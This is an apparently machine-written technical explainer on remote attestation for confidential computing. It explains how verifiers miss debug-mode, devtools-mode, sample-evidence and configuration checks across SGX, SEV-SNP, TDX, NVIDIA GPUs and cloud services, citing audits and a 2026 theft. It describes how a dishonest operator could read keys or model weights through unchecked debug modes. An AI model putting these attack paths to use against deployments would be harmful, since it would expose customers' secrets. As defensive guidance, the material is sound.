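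Harmless failures put pressure on operators to make exceptions, and NVIDIA's service allows this. Nertney describes a policy step in which the verifier's owner can accept a GPU despite some mismatched measurements if the owner knows about the difference. An exception for one measurement is safe only if devtools mode changes a different one. Customers can't confirm this from the troubleshooting guide, which doesn't identify the measurements that devtools mode changes. Version 1 of the claims from NVIDIA's remote service included the indexes of any mismatched measurements, but the definitions of versions 2 and 3 don't include them. NVIDIA's own advice is stricter. It tells customers to restart the GPU in production mode and to stop using the system if the mismatch persists with supported versions.

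### Blackwell and the 2026 drivers

The ready-state issue and the failed attestation probably apply to Blackwell as well as Hopper, at least for driver 580.65.06, because the August 2025 release notes list the issue without limiting it to one generation. The Blackwell GPUs in Intel's sample pass the architecture check with driver 590.48.01, so NVIDIA's claim definitions, which describe the check as accepting only Ampere or Hopper, are out of date.

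There is less evidence for the newer drivers. Intel's sample shows only GPUs that pass. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, which reports tests on Blackwell with driver 595.71.05, confirms that the verifier still compares the GPU's evidence with known-good values but does not mention devtools mode. A GPU in devtools mode probably still fails that comparison. A customer who relies on this should start a test GPU in devtools mode with the intended driver and policy, and confirm that the verifier rejects it.

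Customers also have limited ways to check NVIDIA's claims about its firmware. CENSUS Labs, a security company, tested H100 GPUs with Intel TDX on Google's cloud and found that the core attestation procedures worked as expected. It also found that outsiders could not independently verify the firmware that trust in the system depends on. The kind of test just described shows how one GPU and one verifier behave, but customers still have to trust NVIDIA that the firmware always measures its mode correctly.

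### Why the CPU and GPU reports belong together

A GPU can pass every check and still receive its work from a compromised virtual machine. The driver holds the session key and handles the data before encrypting it, so the GPU's protection depends on the CPU's. Intel states that a GPU is not a complete TEE on its own and recommends composite attestation, in which one result covers both the CPU and the GPU. Intel's service checks the TDX report and forwards the GPU's report to NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel's service returns an error and no token, so the outage does not cause an unchecked GPU to be accepted.

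A good report from a virtual machine and a good report from a GPU don't prove that the two are connected. An operator might own two GPUs, one in protected mode and one in devtools mode, and attach the second to the company's virtual machine. If the operator could present the first GPU's report alongside the virtual machine's, both reports would be genuine and fresh, but the model would go to a GPU that nobody had checked.

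Sending the same nonce to both devices shows that both reports respond to the same request, but not that the devices are connected. The relying party also needs evidence that the attested virtual machine obtained the GPU's report from the GPU it will use. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud describe one way to provide this on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A program inside the virtual machine can fetch the GPU's measurements and record them in a virtual TPM, a software version of a security chip. The TPM signs its records, and the AMD processor attests to the TPM's key. The GPU's measurements therefore reach the relying party through software that the CPU has measured.

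*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, proposes a common format for such combined results. It includes a claim for whether all the parts are provably bound to each other, which can be "true", "false" or "unknown". The relying party should release secrets only if every part is bound and trusted. The draft also assumes that the set of devices stays fixed, because adding a GPU afterwards would make the result outdated.

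Another claim records the purpose of the GPU's attestation. An operator can also use attestation to check the data centre's equipment, and the result of that check should not count as evidence about a customer's protected session.

The draft gives the TDX debug bit its own claim but has no equivalent for GPU debugging or devtools mode. The relying party instead receives the NVIDIA verifier's overall status and, optionally, lists of the measurements that matched, did not match or had no reference value. In the draft's sample result, the GPU has a favourable status even though its fuses are listed as having no reference value. The sample is only an illustration, and it mixes the identifiers of a Hopper and a Blackwell GPU. Still, some of the fuses control debug access, so customers should find out how their verifier treats a missing reference value.

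When a virtual machine uses several GPUs, the host sets each one's mode separately, and a large model may be spread across all of them. Intel's service accepts up to eight GPUs in one request and returns one overall result along with the claims for each GPU. A policy that checks only the first GPU's claims could miss another GPU in devtools mode, so it should also check the overall result and confirm that the number of GPUs is correct.

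### The four combinations

In the table, "debug" for the GPU means devtools mode. The results are for a verifier that checks the CPU's debug field and compares all the GPU's measurements.

| Virtual machine | GPU | CPU check | GPU check | What the operator may be able to reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| production | production | passes | passes | nothing, apart from flaws and physical attacks outside the guarantee |
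| debug | production | fails | passes | everything in the virtual machine, and through it the work on the GPU |
| production | debug | passes | fails | the model, inputs and results on the GPU |
| debug | debug | fails | fails | everything |

When the virtual machine is in debug mode and the GPU is in production mode, the GPU's firewalls still block direct access by the host. The operator can bypass them by reading the session key from the virtual machine's memory and decrypting the data that passes through the bounce buffer. An operator with write access can also change the driver or the program to copy the model out of the GPU by the normal route. A local verifier inside this virtual machine would be worthless, because the operator could change its answer. The relying party should therefore check the CPU's report remotely before trusting anything the virtual machine's software reports about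 the GPU.

In the reverse case, the virtual machine remains intact. The company's limit of 1,000 queries a day still works and the program's private key for signing messages stays secret, because both can remain inside the virtual machine. But the model's weights have to go to the H100's memory, where they sit unencrypted and the operator may be able to copy them if the firewalls are down.

If devtools mode also allows writing, the operator could alter the weights or the results of a calculation. The program in the virtual machine would then sign a false answer with a genuine key, and a customer who checked only the CPU's report would have no reason to doubt it.

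## When does a verifier accept a machine in debug mode?

On most platforms, a verifier accepts a machine in debug mode unless its policy has a rule against it. The attestation report has a genuine signature and gives the debug setting correctly, so the other checks can all succeed. In June 2026 an attacker exploited the lack of such a rule, along with a leaked key, to take about $1.7 million from Taiko, a blockchain system.

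### The full check, in order

A careful verifier first follows the certificates from the key that signed the report to the manufacturer's root key, which it must already hold. This rules out reports from a software imitation of the hardware, because the manufacturer has not certified the imitation's key. *SNPGuard*, by Wilke and Scopelliti, explains that AMD's security processor derives its signing key from a secret in the chip's fuses and the version numbers of its firmware and microcode, so a chip signs with a different key after a firmware update.

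With SGX, the verifier also has to confirm that the quoting enclave, a program that signs reports on behalf of the other enclaves on a machine, is really Intel's. Until early 2026, dcap-qvl, an open-source library for checking SGX and TDX reports, downloaded the data that identify Intel's quoting enclave but never verified the signature on them, as Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53418* (2026) describes. An attacker could forge these data to approve their own quoting enclave, which could then sign false reports, including reports that show debug mode as off. Version 0.3.9 verifies the signature, and Phala's *dstack Security Update* (2026) confirms that the identity check is now mandatory.

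A valid certificate can also belong to a key that has leaked, so the verifier needs the manufacturer's current revocation list. The researchers who developed the TEE.fail attack built a bot that produces fake reports with a genuine SGX attestation key. Intel updated its revocation lists in response, but warns that the bot's sample verification tool still accepts the fake reports because it uses a saved copy of an older list. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack*, which examined Phala's software for running applications in confidential virtual machines, found that the verification library lacked revocation checks.

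Next, the verifier checks the signature on the report itself to confirm that no field has changed since the hardware signed it. An operator cannot change the debug bit in a debug enclave's report from 1 to 0, because the signature would no longer match.

The verifier then checks that the report contains its nonce, which rules out an old report. An AMD report has 64 bytes that the virtual machine can fill with any data, and Wilke and Scopelliti use part of this space for a nonce from the machine's owner. Without a nonce, an operator could save a report from a production launch, restart the program in debug mode and present the saved report.

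Comparing the measurement rules out a different program only for the software that the measurement covers. For an AMD guest, it normally covers the firmware and the initial state of the virtual processors but not the operating system's kernel, so the host could start its own kernel and the measurement would still be correct. Wilke and Scopelliti use firmware that also contains hashes of the kernel, its startup files and its command line. This firmware does not boot if the files from the host do not match the hashes.

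The verifier next checks the debug setting, which is the DEBUG bit on SGX, bit 19 of the policy on SEV-SNP, and the whole "TD Under Debug" group on TDX. This check rules out an operator who can use the vendor's debugging commands to read or change the program.

Other settings rule out less direct ways of getting at the data. *CoRIM profile for AMD SEV-SNP attestation report* (Glaze, 2024) lists the settings in an AMD guest's policy. Besides debugging, migration and shared processor cores, they control whether the host must disable the processor's energy readings and whether the hardware must hide encrypted memory from the host. Both matter because an operator can sometimes infer secrets from energy use or from patterns in the encrypted data.

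Security version numbers let a verifier reject firmware with flaws that the manufacturer has already fixed. If a report is genuine but the machine is behind on security patches, Intel's verification library can return a warning and leave the decision to the relying party. Even a fully patched machine may not receive the best result, "UpToDate". Intel's *SGX Attestation Technical Details* explains that patched machines can have different configurations, and that some are less secure than others. A relying party that requires "UpToDate" will therefore reject some patched machines, but it would accept machines with known flaws if it ignored the status.

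Finally, the verifier has to connect the report to the channel that will carry the secret. *Intel SGX Remote Attestation is not sufficient* (Swami, 2017) describes a real key-management service whose design omitted this step. The customer's software attested an SGX enclave and then sent it a command to generate a key, but nothing tied the command to the attestation. A dishonest provider could let the real enclave answer the attestation and then generate the key in ordinary software, where the provider could read it.

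The usual remedy is to put the program's public key, or a hash of it, in the report. In the protocol that Wilke and Scopelliti use, the virtual machine's report contains the owner's nonce and the machine's half of a Diffie-Hellman exchange. The owner checks the report, computes the shared secret and uses it to encrypt the machine's disk key. Attested TLS applies the same idea to TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. The client has to make every comparison the scheme depends on. Mithril Security's *Identifying a Critical Attestation Bypass Vulnerability in Apache Teaclave* traces a serious flaw in one implementation of attested TLS to a missing check.

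Attested TLS may also have a deeper weakness. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden had tested seven ways of binding an attestation report to a connection, and none prevented relay attacks. In a relay attack, the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data for a malicious one. The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. Binding the report to the connection is still necessary, but current methods do not make it fully reliable.

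### A key server that skips the debug check

Suppose the company's key server checks only the measurement, the signature and the signature's certificates. The operator starts the company's SGX program in debug mode. The program generates its key pair, obtains a report and sends it to the key server. The table shows what a full check would find.

| Check | Finding | Does this server make the check? |
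|---|---|---|
| Certificates and revocation | genuine Intel chip, key not revoked | yes |
| Signature | valid | yes |
| Freshness | nonce matches | no |
| Measurement | 9f3a…c2, as expected | yes |
| Debug setting | **on** | no |
| Other settings | as the company requested | no |
| Security version numbers | current | no |
| Binding to the channel | public key matches the report | no |

The server leaves out five checks, but four of them would have succeeded. Only the debug check would have stopped the release.

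The server encrypts the model's key to the program's public key and sends it. The encryption protects the key on the network, and the program decrypts it in enclave memory. The host then reads the key from that memory. Neither the program nor the server will record an error, because the program has run correctly and the server has received every response it requested.

Adding the missing rule later does not undo the release. The company would have to replace the key and encrypt the model again, and the operator may have copied the model by then.

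### Why developers leave the check out

In Intel's own demonstration of SGX attestation, a report from a debug-mode enclave passes verification. The reader builds a sample enclave in debug mode, generates a report and verifies it on a second machine. The sample verifier checks the report twice, once inside an enclave and once in ordinary memory, and prints "Verification completed successfully" both times.

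Intel has the reader inspect the enclave's attributes by hand only afterwards. Their value is 7, which is 4 + 2 + 1. The 1 means that the processor has initialised the enclave, the 4 means that it is a 64-bit enclave, and the 2 means that it is in debug mode. In production mode, the same enclave's value would be 5.

Intel does not treat this as a fault in the library. It writes that "trusting the quote is not the same as trusting the enclave" and leaves the relying party to check whether it recognises the enclave and its signer, whether the debug attribute is set, whether the quoting enclave is known and current, and whether the enclave's own software is up to date. The demonstration uses version 2.12 of Intel's development kit, so developers should repeat it with the release they use.

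*Demystifying remote attestation by taking it on-chain*, a post on the forum of the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, divides the work in the same way. Its code lets a blockchain check SGX reports, but leaves each application to decide which programs and configurations to accept. A general library has to leave the choice of measurement to the application because it depends on the customer. But hardly any customer wants to send real secrets to a debug enclave, so a library could reject debug enclaves by default and let testers ask for an exception.

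Some developers may also believe that comparing measurements is enough to detect debug mode. In *SGXIO*, Weiser and Werner (2017) write that choosing debug mode gives an SGX enclave a different measurement. Intel's processor manual contradicts this, and Intel has explained why it keeps the measurement the same in both modes. A developer who relied on Weiser and Werner's claim would see no need for a separate debug check.

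Sample code adds to the problem. Intel builds its sample in debug mode to avoid setting up a launch policy or a two-step signing procedure, and warns that production enclaves should always use release mode. A developer who starts from this sample needs a test server that accepts debug enclaves. Once the demonstration works, the developer can forget to add a rule rejecting debug enclaves before real customers arrive, because no test fails without it.

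Testing options can have the same effect. SCONE, a platform for running applications in enclaves, lets a policy tolerate debug mode and outdated firmware. A policy can also ignore every security advisory with a single wildcard, which SCONE offers to simplify testing. If someone copies such a policy to a production server, the server will accept machines that are open to the operator and missing security fixes. An explicit option is easier to find than a forgotten check, because a reviewer can search the policy for "debug-mode".

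Other tools differ in whether they reject debug enclaves by default. As of 2025, Gramine, which runs ordinary Linux programs in SGX enclaves, rejected them in its attested TLS code unless the developer turned on a setting with "INSECURE" in its name. Open Enclave, an enclave development kit, returned the debug flag among the attributes of a verified enclave and left the calling program to check it.

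Attestation services can also leave the decision to the relying party. Microsoft's documented default policy for SGX in Azure Attestation accepted an enclave whether its debug claim was true or false, and copied the value into the signed result. Intel Trust Authority likewise included a "debuggable" claim in its results, which a customer's policy could test. A relying party that checks only the service's signature on such a result can accept a debug enclave, just as one that checks only the hardware's signature can. Defaults change between releases, so an operator of a key server should send it a report from a debug enclave and confirm that the server rejects it.

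The name of an attestation service does not indicate whether the enclaves it checks are in debug or production mode. On Intel's forum, a user asked whether he could safely use Intel's "Development Attestation Service" to check production enclaves. Another user replied that, as far as he knew, the development and production services differed only in which client certificates they accepted.

### Missing checks in real systems

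The Taiko theft happened in a production system and caused a confirmed loss. Taiko is a rollup, a system that processes transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain and sends the results back to it. Programs in SGX enclaves certify those results, and a contract on Ethereum checks each enclave's attestation before authorising the enclave.

BlockSec, a blockchain security company, describes two separate failures on 22 June 2026. Someone had committed the private key for signing Taiko's enclaves to a public GitHub repository. The attacker used this key to sign the description of an enclave, which they launched in debug mode. The contract had no rule against debug mode and registered the enclave as authorised. The attacker then submitted forged proofs.

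The Block's *Ethereum Layer 2 Taiko halts block production following exploit* reports that contracts on Ethereum accepted messages never sent on Taiko's own chain and released assets in return. Taiko confirmed losses of about $1.7 million, stopped producing blocks and urged users to withdraw their funds.

The attacker wanted false results approved by an authorised enclave and did not need a customer's data. As explained earlier, either read or write access is enough to produce such results.

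A rule against debug mode would have stopped the attack that BlockSec describes, but the leaked key would still have been dangerous. If a policy accepts every program with the developer's signature, anyone who has the key can sign a malicious program and run it in production mode. So the policy also has to check the program's measurement.

Taiko had also commissioned outside reviews. OpenZeppelin's *Taiko Shasta Protocol Re-Audit* assumes that SGX is secure and that nobody has compromised the attestation process. Auditors of a large system often have to make assumptions like this, but the owner then needs a separate review of the attestation code, including its policy.

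Other auditors have found gaps in debug checks without reporting a theft. Veridise (2025) audited an oracle, a service that supplies a blockchain with outside data, and found that the verification code did not reject debug mode, though the check on the blockchain did. Anyone who relied on the verification code alone would have accepted a debug enclave.

zkSecurity's audit of dstack includes a finding titled "Incomplete TD Under Debug Checks". As noted earlier, a verifier has to test every bit in that group. The auditors also recommended a separate review of dcap-qvl, the library with the quoting-enclave flaw described above, because it was outside their scope.

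Even Nitro's zeroed measurements do not protect every caller. Cantina reviewed a library that checks Nitro attestation documents on a blockchain and leaves the comparison of measurements to the calling program. A caller that checks only whether the measurements are present and have the right length will accept all-zero measurements. Cantina criticizes the documentation for never mentioning debug mode or zeros, which leaves developers unaware that they need to check for them. It does not count this as a false acceptance by the library.

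A verifier can also wrongly accept a report when a value is missing. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64186* (2025) describes how a verification library from Evervault, a company that hosts enclaves, could accept attestation documents with incomplete measurements. Similarly, the rule "reject if debug is true" accepts a report with no debug field, which the rule "accept only if debug is false" would reject.

### Making the check harder to forget

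Each platform stores its debug setting in a different place, so anyone writing a verifier has to learn every format. RFC 9711 (2025), the IETF standard by Lundblade and colleagues, replaces these formats with one debug-status claim. The claim has five values, numbered 0 to 4 in the binary encoding, and the company's key server could treat them as follows.

| Number | Debug status | Decision | Reason |
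|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | enabled | refuse | the operator may have access now |
| 1 | disabled | refuse | the operator may have changed the program earlier |
| 2 | disabled since boot | accept | nobody has had debug access since the start |
| 3 | disabled permanently | accept | only the manufacturer could turn debugging back on |
| 4 | disabled fully and permanently | accept | nobody can turn debugging back on |

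The server can then apply the same rule to every platform, requiring the claim to be present with a value of at least 2. A verifier that translates SGX or SEV-SNP reports into this format could reasonably give a production instance the value 2, because the host cannot normally change the setting after launch. However, the verifier must translate the reports correctly, and the relying party must still apply the rule.

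Developers can also publish the expected debug setting with the expected measurement. CoRIM, a proposed IETF format, puts these reference values in a machine-readable file. In Glaze's version for AMD, a field called `is-debug` takes its value from bit 19 of the guest's policy. The company could publish a file with the measurement 9f3a…c2 and `is-debug` set to false. A verifier that compares every value in the file would then reject a debug guest without needing a separate rule for debug mode.

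The file has to include `is-debug` for this to work. Glaze's draft distinguishes a value of 0 from an unset value, so omitting `is-debug` is not the same as requiring it to be false. The draft also allows a second, AMD-specific name for the same flag, and a verifier should recognise both. The draft, which expired in April 2025, does not cover complex policy decisions.

A relying party can instead store the release conditions with each secret. The company's key server would release the model's key only if the enclave has the expected measurement and debug mode is off. Developers could still test the exchange with a separate test key. The company then would not need an attestation service to reject debug enclaves, as long as the service passes on the debug setting correctly.

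Relying parties may also want to know which code made the checks. TrustMee, a system by Sadri Sinaki and colleagues, includes in its signed result a hash of the platform-specific code that parsed and authenticated the evidence. A relying party can therefore require code that it has reviewed and knows extracts the debug setting correctly. For one kind of container, TrustMee also lists the permitted commands and debug settings as separate claims. Trustee, the verifier that TrustMee extends, gives only a hash of the whole container policy, so a relying party cannot read the individual settings from it.

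Hardware can make a forgotten rule less dangerous by changing a device's keys along with its mode. DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, is a standard method for deriving a device's keys as it starts. In Google's Open Profile for DICE, the inputs include the device's mode, which can be "not configured", "normal", "debug" or "recovery". Slightly simplified, the device computes

$$K = F(\text{device secret},\ \text{code},\ \text{configuration},\ \text{mode},\ \dots)$$

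where *F* is a one-way function. A device in debug mode therefore has different keys from the same device in normal mode. SGX separates sealing keys in a similar way, but DICE also separates the keys with which a device identifies itself to others.

A device in debug mode cannot prove that it holds the private key it uses in normal mode. If the company has registered the matching public key, it will reject the device even without a rule about debug mode. This protection disappears if the company accepts any key with a valid certificate from the device, because the debug-mode key can have one too. The company's verifier then has to read the mode from the certificate.

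### An exception for debug enclaves behind a trusted hypervisor

Weiser and Werner propose a setting in which a verifier could safely accept debug enclaves. In 2017 developers needed an Intel licence to run SGX enclaves in production mode, and Intel's evaluation kit could launch only debug enclaves. Weiser and Werner wanted to give small businesses and open-source developers the same protection without a licence.

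The SGXIO system runs the ordinary operating system in a virtual machine above a small, trusted hypervisor. Intel processors let a hypervisor intercept chosen SGX instructions from a virtual machine. SGXIO's hypervisor intercepts EDBGRD and EDBGWR, which read and write a debug enclave's memory. The hypervisor can then still inspect or change the enclaves, but the operating system can't, even though their debug bits remain on.

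A debug enclave's report looks the same whether or not the hypervisor blocks the instructions, so a remote verifier cannot tell from the report alone. SGXIO therefore runs one special enclave in production mode. As the computer starts, each stage of the software measures the next and records the result in a TPM, a separate security chip. The production enclave sends the TPM a nonce, receives a signed copy of the measurements and checks that the expected hypervisor has started. The remote party attests this enclave first, and accepts the debug enclaves only if the production enclave confirms that the hypervisor is the expected one.

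The special enclave must also confirm that the TPM is in its own computer. Otherwise, an attacker could start a malicious hypervisor and forward the enclave's request to a TPM in another computer that runs the correct software. Weiser and Werner solve this by giving the enclave the local TPM's public key in advance, for example when a company assembles the system. The enclave seals this key so that only the same processor can recover it.

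Stored data need a further precaution because a debug enclave gets the same sealing keys from the processor whether or not the hypervisor protects it. An attacker could therefore start the computer with a different hypervisor, debug the enclave and read its keys. In SGXIO, the special production enclave can derive the sealing keys instead, and it provides them only after verifying the hypervisor.

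This arrangement assumes that the hypervisor is trustworthy and stays uncompromised. Weiser and Werner recommend seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification. They exclude physical attacks because they aim to protect users from malicious software in the operating system. Under these conditions the exception is sound, and the verifier replaces the debug rule with stronger evidence about who can use the debug instructions.

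A rented server does not meet these conditions, because the cloud provider controls the hypervisor and has physical access to the TPM. Weiser and Werner state that customers who do not trust their provider need real production enclaves. The company's key server should therefore refuse a debug enclave even if the operator promises that its hypervisor blocks debugging.

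## Can a development build pass when the hardware's debug mode is off?

The hardware's debug flag shows whether the host can use the vendor's debugging commands on a protected program, but not what the program itself lets people do. If the company's developers leave a remote shell in a build, anyone who can log in to it can read the model's key from memory, even with debug mode off. A build that accepts a test password known to the whole team has a similar weakness, and so does one that writes users' inputs to a log outside the TEE.

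Suppose the operator starts such a development build in production mode. The attestation report shows a valid signature, current firmware and debug mode off. Its measurement is 4b71…0e, the correct hash of the development build. Unlike SGX's debug mode, a development build changes the measurement but not the debug flag, so the company's key server will reject the build only if it requires the release build's measurement, 9f3a…c2.

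Many policies are looser than that. Microsoft's *Claim sets* advises SGX customers to check who signed an enclave rather than its measurement, because the measurement changes with every edit to the code. Such a policy accepts every build signed with the developer's key, including any test builds. The developer can prevent this by signing test builds with a different key. Another option is to give them a different product ID, a number that SGX reports separately, and have the policy check it.

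### Google's debug and production images

Google's Confidential Space runs a customer's container (a packaged program) on a small operating system inside a confidential virtual machine. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images* describes two versions of that operating system. The production image locks the operator out. The debug image lets the operator log in remotely with full administrator rights and keeps the machine running after the program finishes, and neither feature requires the hardware's debug mode.

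The same container can run on either image. Google's attestation service gives the relying party a signed token, and Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* lists the claims that a policy can test.

| Claim | Production image | Debug image |
|---|---|---|
| `hwmodel`: type of TEE | for example, INTEL_TDX | the same |
| `swname`: software name | CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE | the same |
| `image_digest`: hash of the container | hash of the company's program | the same |
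| `dbgstat`: debug status | disabled-since-boot | enable |
| `support_attributes`: support status | for example, STABLE and USABLE | none |

A policy that tests only the first three claims accepts the debug image. The line `assertion.dbgstat == "disabled-since-boot"` rejects it. Google recommends requiring STABLE among the support attributes, which also rejects the debug image, along with deprecated and experimental production images.

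Google uses the `dbgstat` claim to report the debug status of the software image, which the IETF's definition allows. A verifier that set this claim from the TDX debug bit alone would report debugging as disabled on Google's debug image. The verifier should report "disabled since boot" only if it also knows that the measured software has no debugging tools.

Google's list also includes a claim for the GPU's mode, `cc_mode`, with the values OFF, ON and DEVTOOLS. NVIDIA's own claims have no equivalent. A Confidential Space customer can therefore reject devtools mode by requiring `cc_mode` to be ON.

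These claims protect only customers who check them. Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025), in *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, reviewed the system for Google on behalf of the security company NCC Group. In the setup they studied, the program runs on Google's cloud, Intel's service issues the token, and Amazon's cloud releases the data to whoever presents an acceptable token. They found no major vulnerability in the design, but warned that a customer who leaves the STABLE check out of the Amazon policy could let the program run on a debug image, where the operator could log in and steal the token. They listed no control against this mistake. Google's documentation mentions the claim, but Pey and colleagues doubted that all readers would appreciate its importance, and recommended that Amazon policies explicitly require it.

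### Simulated hardware and sample evidence

Developers often write attestation code on computers that have no TEE, so test tools provide a substitute. Confidential Containers, an open-source project for running containers in confidential virtual machines, has a "sample" attester that produces evidence in the right format without TEE hardware. NVIDIA's quickstart guide for Trustee, the project's verifier and key server, explains how to set up a local test instance. It warns that this setup has no TEE, produces no real hardware evidence and is unsuitable for production.

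The usual certificate check rejects a simulated SGX enclave. Sample evidence is more dangerous because a verifier that supports it processes it separately, without a manufacturer's certificate to check. The evidence is labelled "sample", and the policy has to reject that type.

Trustee's default policy for releasing secrets rejects sample evidence, but it accepts evidence from any real TEE, with no guarantee about the firmware or software inside. Developers who want to test with sample evidence have to replace this policy, and Trustee's client includes one that allows every request. If they leave that policy in place on a production server, anyone who can reach the server can obtain the secrets without a TEE.

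A policy that looks strict can also accept sample evidence. Red Hat's *7.13. Trustee 값, 정책 및 시크릿 구성*, a Korean-language chapter on configuring Trustee, gives an example policy that scores the evidence for hardware, software and configuration. The hardware score starts at 97, a failure, and the software score starts at 33, a warning. Sample evidence receives a passing hardware score of 2 if its version number is on the list of reference values, and a passing software score of 3 if its launch digest is listed. The hardware does not authenticate the version number or the launch digest, so whoever writes the evidence can choose both. Operators of production servers should delete the lines that begin with `input.sample` and remove any reference values left over from testing.

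### Verifiers that warn and still issue a token

A verifier can find a development build and still return a signed token. Intel's *Attestation Policies V2* (2024) explains that Intel Trust Authority does this by default. A customer can apply up to ten policies to a request. The service lists the policies the machine satisfied under `policy_ids_matched` and the others under `policy_ids_unmatched`. Unless an error occurs, it issues a token even if the machine fails a policy.

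In Intel's sample token, the TDX debug flag is false, but two of the four policies are unmatched and the GPU's measurements have failed their comparison. A key server that checks only Intel's signature would accept this token. The service returns an error if its built-in policy fails, but passing that policy confirms only that the service can verify the evidence. Intel warns customers never to rely on the built-in policy alone.

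The service refuses to issue a token when a policy doesn't match only if `PolicyMustMatch` is true, and it is false by default. Whoever sends the attestation request chooses this setting, so a relying party that did not send the request should inspect the token instead. Checking that the token lists no unmatched policies isn't enough, because a request with no policies also produces a token without that list. The key server should require its own policy's identifier under `policy_ids_matched`. It should also check the policy's hash against the expected value, since Intel includes the hash so that customers can detect later edits.

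Microsoft's attestation service allows the same pattern. Its sample policy for machines with a TPM permits every machine and adds a claim called `PlatformAttested` only if secure boot is on, boot debugging is off and several other conditions hold. The rules that add claims "can't be used to fail attestation", so a machine with boot debugging on still gets a token without that claim. To reject such a machine, the relying party must require `PlatformAttested` to be true.

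There are good reasons to warn without rejecting. An operator introducing a new policy may want to know how many machines would fail before locking them out, and two relying parties may reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence. But a warning leaves the decision to the relying party, and a developer who assumes that receiving a token means attestation succeeded will never make it.

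### Kernel debugging and secure boot

A confidential virtual machine runs a whole operating system, which has its own debugging features. A kernel debugger can read and change anything the operating system can reach, including the company's program. Enabling the debugger inside the virtual machine leaves AMD's debug bit at 0.

Secure boot blocks boot software that lacks a trusted signature. Microsoft's *What is guest attestation for confidential VMs?* lists checking for secure boot as one purpose of attestation, since secure boot protects the firmware, boot loader and kernel from malware. Without it, the machine could start an altered kernel that gives the operator access.

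On Azure, the virtual TPM also records how the machine started. Microsoft combines this signed record with the AMD hardware report, and Azure's service turns the evidence into claims. The table shows some of these claims from a sample token Microsoft published.

| Claim | Sample value | What the opposite value would mean |
|---|---|---|
| `x-ms-sevsnpvm-is-debuggable` | false | the host can use AMD's debugging commands |
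| `secureboot` | true | the machine may have started untrusted boot software |
| `x-ms-azurevm-bootdebug-enabled` | false | debugging was on during startup |
| `x-ms-azurevm-kerneldebug-enabled` | false | the operating system's kernel is open to a debugger |
| `x-ms-azurevm-testsigning-enabled` | false | the system accepts code signed for testing |

Only the first claim concerns the hardware's debug mode. The sample token also lists the machine's console as enabled. A console does not by itself let anyone log in, but a customer who wants no interactive access should find out what the console allows.

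The token comes from a guide to releasing keys from Azure Key Vault. The guide's sample policy tests only the claims that the machine uses SEV-SNP and that it is a "compliant" Azure confidential virtual machine. Compliance does not necessarily rule out kernel debugging. Customers can also require `secureboot` to be true and each of the debugging and test-signing claims to be false.

The sample machine runs Ubuntu, but test signing and several of the other settings are Windows boot options. On Linux, "false" may mean only that nobody set the Windows option. Linux customers should also check a measurement of the kernel and its command line, where debugging options usually appear.

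Other clouds may not offer comparable claims. *Lesson from Cloud Confidential Computing Remote Attestation Sample* (Suzaki, 2026) compared attestation on several clouds. The evidence always showed that the machine ran on confidential-computing hardware, but not whether secure boot was on or storage was encrypted. Customers cannot rely on defaults either. Secure boot is off by default in the setup described in Red Hat's *Chapter 5. Deploying Confidential Containers on Azure*, which covers a preview feature that Red Hat does not recommend for production.

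### Configuration loaded after the measurement

Even a release build can behave like a development build if the operator controls its configuration. Suppose the company's program has an environment variable (a setting supplied at startup) that controls how much it logs. The operator sets it to the most detailed level, and the program writes users' inputs to its output. Google Cloud lets developers redirect a program's output to a logging service, so those inputs could leave the TEE. The container's hash does not change, because the setting is not part of the container.

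Google has separate claims for such changes. A policy can require `env_override` to be empty, which rejects any environment variable the operator has overwritten. It can also require `cmd_override` to be empty, which does the same for the startup command.

Confidential Containers has a similar problem because it uses one general-purpose virtual machine image for many programs. The operator supplies the configuration at launch, including the address of the key server. Confidential DevHub's *Configure the Trustee operator* warns that a rogue administrator can change these values to make the program contact a different server or use an unencrypted connection.

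A talk at FOSDEM, an open-source developer conference, describes the usual remedy. The host puts a hash of the configuration in a field of the hardware's attestation report (HOSTDATA on SEV-SNP, MRCONFIGID on TDX), and software inside the virtual machine checks the configuration against the hash. In Edgeless Systems' Contrast, the relying party's software also checks that the hash is on a list of permitted configurations. Without this check, the operator could supply a malicious configuration together with its correct hash. In Microsoft's sample token, HOSTDATA is all zeros, so a customer learns nothing about the configuration from it.

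This remedy suits configuration that is known at launch and contains no secrets, since the host can read it. But programs also receive files and keys after launch. For example, a Python interpreter can have the same measurement no matter which Python program it later loads.

*SinClave* (Gregor, Krahn and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can defeat attestation. An SGX report describes an enclave as it was when the processor initialised it, so a verifier could not tell a new, unconfigured enclave from one an adversary had already configured. The adversary could then use genuine reports from the configured enclave to make software outside it pass attestation. The attack needed neither debug mode nor a flaw in the processor. It worked against both frameworks tested, SCONE and SGX-LKL, and exposed the user's configuration and secrets.

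SGX-LKL already tried to prevent this by having its enclaves accept configuration only from a trusted party, but the choice of that party was not part of the enclave's measurement. A statement in the part of the report that programs can fill in also cannot prove that an enclave is unconfigured, because an adversary who controls the enclave controls that statement.

The remedy that Gregor and colleagues propose is to give each enclave its own measurement. The verifier issues a unique token, and the host adds a page to the enclave that contains the token and the verifier's identity. Slightly simplified, the measurement becomes

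$$M = H(\text{program} \,\|\, \text{token} \,\|\, \text{verifier's identity})$$

The enclave accepts configuration only from the verifier named on the page, and the verifier accepts each token only once. If an adversary replaces the verifier's identity on the page with its own, the measurement changes and the real verifier rejects the enclave. If the adversary leaves the verifier's identity in place, the enclave rejects the adversary's configuration.

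The verifier can calculate each new measurement in 32 microseconds, because it saves the hash function's state after hashing the program and continues from there. Fetching the extra page adds about 26 milliseconds to each start. In tests with complete programs, running time rose by 1.03% for a simple Python application, 2.49% for image classification and 13.2% for training a small image model in PyTorch. Gregor and colleagues call these increases negligible, which understates the last one. A longer training run should slow down by a smaller percentage, because most of the added work happens at startup.

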